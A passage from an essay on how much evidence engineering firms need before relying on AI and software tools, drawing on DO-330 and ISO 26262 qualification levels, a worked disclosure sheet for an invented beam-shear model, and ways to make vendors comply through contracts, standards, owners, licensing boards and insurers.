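If nobody verifies the output, the amount of evidence depends on how critical the aircraft software is, from level A (the most critical) to level D, and on what an error in the tool could do. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, by a company that sells testing tools, sets out the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs):

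| What could go wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| The tool could miss an error, and developers skip other work because of its result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| The tool could miss an error, but developers skip no other work | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool at TQL-1 must meet 76 objectives, while one at TQL-5 must meet only 14. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are at TQL-5, where the user needs no evidence of how the developer made the tool.

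DO-330 also sensibly limits how far a customer can rely on a tool when the supplier withholds information, without ruling the tool out. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that if a supplier does not provide the records for TQL-4, the customer can qualify the tool at TQL-5 instead. The customer can then use the tool's result for the item it checked, but not as a reason to skip other work.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, deals more directly with whether anyone would notice an error. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch describe how they apply it. They first ask whether a tool failure could put a safety-related fault into the product or let one go unnoticed. If it could, they list the possible failures and look for steps in the existing process that would catch each one. For example, a program that compresses files for release might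 corrupt them, but comparing the files before and after would reveal the corruption.

The chance of detection then determines the tool confidence level (TCL). For tools whose failure could affect safety, Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* assigns TCL1 if detection is very likely, TCL2 if it is less likely and TCL3 if it is unlikely. Tools at TCL1 need no qualification. For the others, the work required also depends on how serious an error would be, judged by how critical the part of the car is.

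The level applies to a specific use of the tool, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* stresses, so one program can have several levels. If the engineer in Florida used the casting program to compare early designs and then ran the slow simulation on the final one, the program would be at TCL1 by analogy. If the engineer relied only on the 420 kN figure when sealing the drawings, it would be at TCL3. Learned models may often fall in the higher levels. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) warns of this for the tools that developers use to train and test neural networks, because other steps seldom reveal the tools' errors.

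Engineers could use the same logic for buildings and pipelines. Pothon notes that the committee behind DO-330 wanted other fields to use it, provided that each sets its own criteria and levels. But both schemes date from 2011 and were designed around conventional software, so they are a better guide to how much evidence a tool needs than to what evidence would justify trusting a learned model. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that good modelling practice for learned models has lagged behind their use.

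### How much to ask of each tool

A version for engineering software might have the following four groups, inferred from the two schemes. The boundaries between the groups are a matter of judgment.

| Seriousness of an error | Can the engineer check the output? | Example | Items to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | Suggested dimensions in a sketch | Version, known failures |
| Minor | No | Ranking of street lamps for replacement | Also the range and origin of the data, results by subgroup and decision criteria |
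| Serious | Yes | Strength prediction, followed by a slow simulation | All nine |
| Serious | No | Ranking of gas mains, or the remaining life of a bridge | All nine, with a confidential inspection or formal qualification to confirm them |

A check counts only if the engineer does it for every output the design relies on. A firm that owns a simulation program but is too busy to run it belongs in the "no" rows.

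The firm should also decide in advance what it will do if evidence is missing. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes recording this for each unit of work in a project, along with the inputs for which the arrangement is valid and the rule for accepting a result. Tan tried the method on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-generated program that drew the part passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses were also favourable, but the evidence that the mesh was fine enough fell short of the standard set beforehand, so the stress criteria could not pass under the rules and the decision went to an engineer. This single study, run by the method's author, does not show that the method makes designs safer, but it does show how a rule written in advance can prevent favourable results from being accepted without enough evidence.

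### A completed sheet for a beam-shear tool

Suppose the Florida firm is also designing two foundation slabs without stirrups, one with an effective depth of 400 millimetres and the other 1,800 millimetres. A vendor offers a learned model that predicts the shear strength of such slabs. The tool and its figures are invented, but the mix of depths resembles that of the published tests.

| Item | Vendor's entry |
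|---|---|
| Product and version | Shear model 3.2, fixed on 1 June 2026 |
| Intended use | Shear strength of reinforced-concrete beams and slab strips without stirrups, under steady loads |
| Range of the training data | Depth 80 to 1,400 mm; concrete 15 to 75 MPa; steel 0.4 to 4 per cent; largest stones 6 to 32 mm |
| Origin of data and labels | 1,000 published laboratory tests to failure; no simulations or code formulas |
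| Held-out test | 150 of the 1,000, from laboratories whose tests were not in the training set |
| Decision criteria | Green if predicted strength is at least 1.3 times the load; uses the average prediction; if stone size is blank, assumes 20 mm. The user can change all three |
| Uncertainty | A cautious strength that 95 per cent of similar beams should reach; none above 1,000 mm, because there are too few tests |
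| Changes | 60 days' notice, with the effect on 200 reference beams; old versions available for two years |
| Logs | Inputs, settings, version and output, saved with each project |
| Testing | Customers may test the tool with any inputs and publish the results |
| Known failures | Overestimates deep beams; version 3.1 misread stone sizes entered in inches |

The results by depth take up the rest of the page:

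| Effective depth | Training tests | Held-out tests | Average of measured ÷ predicted strength | Lowest ratio | Cautious strength ÷ predicted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 mm | 760 | 120 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 501 to 1,000 mm | 75 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 1,001 to 1,400 mm | 15 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 | Not given |
| Over 1,400 mm | 0 | 0 | No data | No data | Not given |

Across all 150 held-out tests, the ratio of measured to predicted strength averages 1.00. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its predictions are right on average, and an engineer who saw only that figure would have no reason to treat the two slabs differently.

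For the thinner slab, the tool predicts a strength of 320 kN per metre of width against a load of 160 kN per metre, and shows a green mark. The engineer confirms that the concrete, steel and stones are within the listed ranges and that the program has not filled in any missing values. The cautious strength is 0.79 × 320, or about 253 kN per metre, well above the load. The engineer accepts the tool for choosing this slab's thickness, and checks the final design against the current building code before sealing it.

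For the thicker slab, the tool predicts a strength of 1,350 kN against a load of 900 kN and again shows a green mark. But no beam in the data was more than 1,400 millimetres deep, and the predictions get worse as depth increases. The worst of the five deep beams failed at 0.62 times its predicted strength. At that ratio, the slab would fail at 837 kN, which is below the load. The ratio could be even lower for the slab, because it is deeper than any of those beams. The engineer does not use the tool for this slab and either adds stirrups or relies on a code that allows for the size effect.

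The sheet contains no individual test results, so a rival could not train a model on it. Completing it should cost even small vendors little, because most entries record things they had to know to train and sell the model, and sorting existing results by depth takes perhaps a day. New tests on deep beams would be expensive, so vendors should have to report how many tests they have in each group, even if there are none, but should not have to run more.

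A more serious worry is that nobody will read the page, which is the reason American regulators gave when they withdrew the model cards for hospital software. The program should therefore check the engineer's inputs against the page. When the engineer enters a beam depth of 1,800 millimetres, the program should replace the green mark with a notice that the deepest training beam measured 1,400 millimetres. People who estimated apartment prices corrected a model's errors better when they saw a similar warning. The full page would then be for whoever chooses the firm's software and anyone who later has to find out what went wrong.

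### Ways to make vendors comply

No single body can require every engineering software vendor to provide such a sheet. The possible routes differ in how developed they are and how much pressure they put on vendors.

| Route | Present state | Power over vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | Legal guides recommend written specifications and notice of changes | Strong for large customers, weak for small firms |
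| Technical standards | A general vocabulary exists; work on engineering models is under way | None until a contract, owner or regulator cites them |
| Owners' specifications | Standard construction contracts have no AI terms, so each owner must write its own | Potentially strong, because owners pay for the work |
| Licensing boards | Rules and guidance apply to engineers | Indirect, through engineers who stop using a tool |
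| Insurers | Many have excluded AI from policies renewed since January 2026 | Indirect, and so far aimed at policyholders |

### Purchase contracts

A contract can turn the sheet from a description into a promise. According to Mondaq's guide for customers and suppliers, agreements on AI software are moving away from promises of accuracy in general. Suppliers tie performance to documented specifications and commit to being open about known limitations. A completed sheet could serve as the specification. In plain words, the terms for the beam-shear tool might be:

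- The sheet is accurate for the version supplied, and none of the held-out tests influenced the model's training.
- The vendor will give 60 days' notice of any update that changes a prediction for the reference beams by more than 2 per cent, and the customer can keep the old version for two years.
- The customer may test the tool and publish the results, including the version number.
- The vendor will tell every customer about an error that could make a design unsafe within five working days of confirming it.
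- If an entry on the sheet is false and the customer relied on it, the vendor will pay for checking and correcting the affected designs.

These terms are examples. The notice period and the commitment to describe limitations follow current practice, while the rights to publish and to make a claim over a false entry are inferred from what engineers need.

Many vendors will resist the second term because it restricts the freedom to update that Mondaq advises suppliers to keep. They would also have to maintain several versions at once. They could charge more for a fixed version, which only firms that seal work based on the tool would need to buy.

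A lawyer working from a general checklist could easily miss what matters to an engineer. The National Law Review's *The Risk Landscape* (2026) discusses the origin of training data mainly as a copyright problem. A vendor could guarantee that it had the right to use every beam test in its training data without revealing that nearly all the beams were shallow. An engineer therefore needs to help write the specification.

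Disclosure could also move more liability onto the engineer. If a vendor states that the deepest beam in its training data measured 1,400 millimetres, an engineer who relies on a prediction for an 1,800-millimetre beam will find it harder to blame the vendor. That is fair if the sheet is correct, because the engineer chose to go beyond it, but it would be unfair if the vendor could disown a false entry under a general disclaimer. Mondaq suggests dividing risk in proportion to control. On that principle, the engineer should be liable for choosing to use the tool on a particular slab, and the vendor for the accuracy of the sheet.

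A small firm can seldom negotiate such terms with a large software company. It can decline to rely on a tool that comes without a sheet, at least for serious work, but the vendor loses little if other customers keep using the tool. An association of engineering firms could help by publishing a standard set of terms. The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) has already issued AI guidelines to its members, summarised in *AI Risks Get Real* (Greengard, 2025). They include regular audits, data quality and human oversight, and ACEC expressly does not present them as a standard of care. The guidelines cover how firms govern their own use of AI, so a set of terms for vendors would complement them.

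A shared sheet would also save firms from duplicating each other's work. Greengard quotes Mark Blankenship, a risk manager at the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, who found about 100 programs with AI features for architecture, engineering and construction in one web search and more than 1,100 about a year later. If 500 firms each spent a day getting the same facts from one vendor, they would spend 500 working days collecting information that the vendor could write up in a few days.

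Some large customers already reject products that they cannot inspect. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues considered commercial AI assistants that connect to design and simulation programs, but built their own system because the commercial products did not meet their requirements for inspection, reproducible results and traceability. Vendors have more reason to disclose if their customers can build their own tools, though few small firms could.

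### Technical standards

A standard gives customers and vendors a common set of definitions, so that "held-out" or "known limitation" means the same on every sheet. The broadest candidate is ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) describes as a taxonomy of information elements that helps people in any kind of organisation identify and meet the need for transparency. CEN-CENELEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) is the same standard, adopted by the European standards bodies. The standard has to suit every use of AI, so engineers would still need to add their own items, such as the range of beam depths. It can organise what a vendor discloses, but a vendor has to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.

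The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is doing work closer to engineering. Its *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists a published standard for computer models in solid mechanics and a subcommittee, number 70, on machine learning. ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* listed a meeting of the subcommittee in May 2026. The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer, reviews reactor models for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and presented his own framework for judging machine-learned models in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. He also belongs to a working group on simulation governance at NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation.

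Guidance from ASME or NAFEMS would be voluntary. It could gain force as the nuclear industry's guideline on commercial software did, when the Commission endorsed it and buyers began asking suppliers for the evidence. The main drawback is that standards are slow to write, because a committee needs the agreement of vendors as well as users. A standard that takes five years to write will describe tools that are no longer sold. A simple sheet could be introduced sooner and adopt the standard's definitions later.

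### Owners, licensing boards and insurers

The owners of roads, pipelines and public buildings may have the most influence over vendors. If a state transport department accepted a prediction for a bridge only when the tool had a completed sheet, every firm bidding for its work would ask the vendor for one. Owners also bear the consequences of a bad ranking or a weak slab for decades.

The Legal 500's *Addressing The AI Liability Gap In Construction Contracts* (2026) reports that none of the construction industry's standard contract templates covers responsible use of AI or liability for it. The article suggests clauses that ban all AI tools except those listed in an attachment, and that require any document containing AI output to carry a label naming the tool. An owner could list only tools with a completed sheet, which would give vendors an incentive to complete one.

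Another of the suggested clauses would make the firm that uses AI cover the other party's losses from errors in the AI's output. An engineering firm could then owe the owner for the whole loss, while an ordinary software licence limited the vendor's liability to a few thousand dollars. An owner that adopts the clause should at least accept a sheet that the vendor vouches for as evidence that the firm took care. Otherwise the firm has to cover the losses even though only the vendor has the relevant information.

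Licensing boards can discipline engineers but not software companies. A board could require engineers to keep the sheet with the sealed drawings for any AI tool that had a serious effect on the design. That would put pressure on vendors through their customers, but if a vendor refused to supply the sheet, the engineer would be breaking the rule. A fairer rule would let engineers either keep a completed sheet that covers the design or check the output by an independent method. The North Carolina guidelines already require engineers to be capable of reproducing an output without AI, so the second option would add little to their duties there. For a failure ranking that nobody can reproduce, keeping the sheet would be the only option.

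The Legal 500 reports that many property and casualty insurers introduced standard AI exclusions in policies renewing on or after 1 January 2026. It advises owners to make firms state in writing whether their general and professional liability policies limit cover for AI, and to require cover without a generative AI exclusion. A blanket exclusion would apply to both foundation slabs, although the evidence supports using the tool for only one of them. An insurer could instead cover work within the range on a completed sheet and exclude work outside it. To set a premium, the insurer would need claims records showing which tool and version a firm had used, which the logs would provide.
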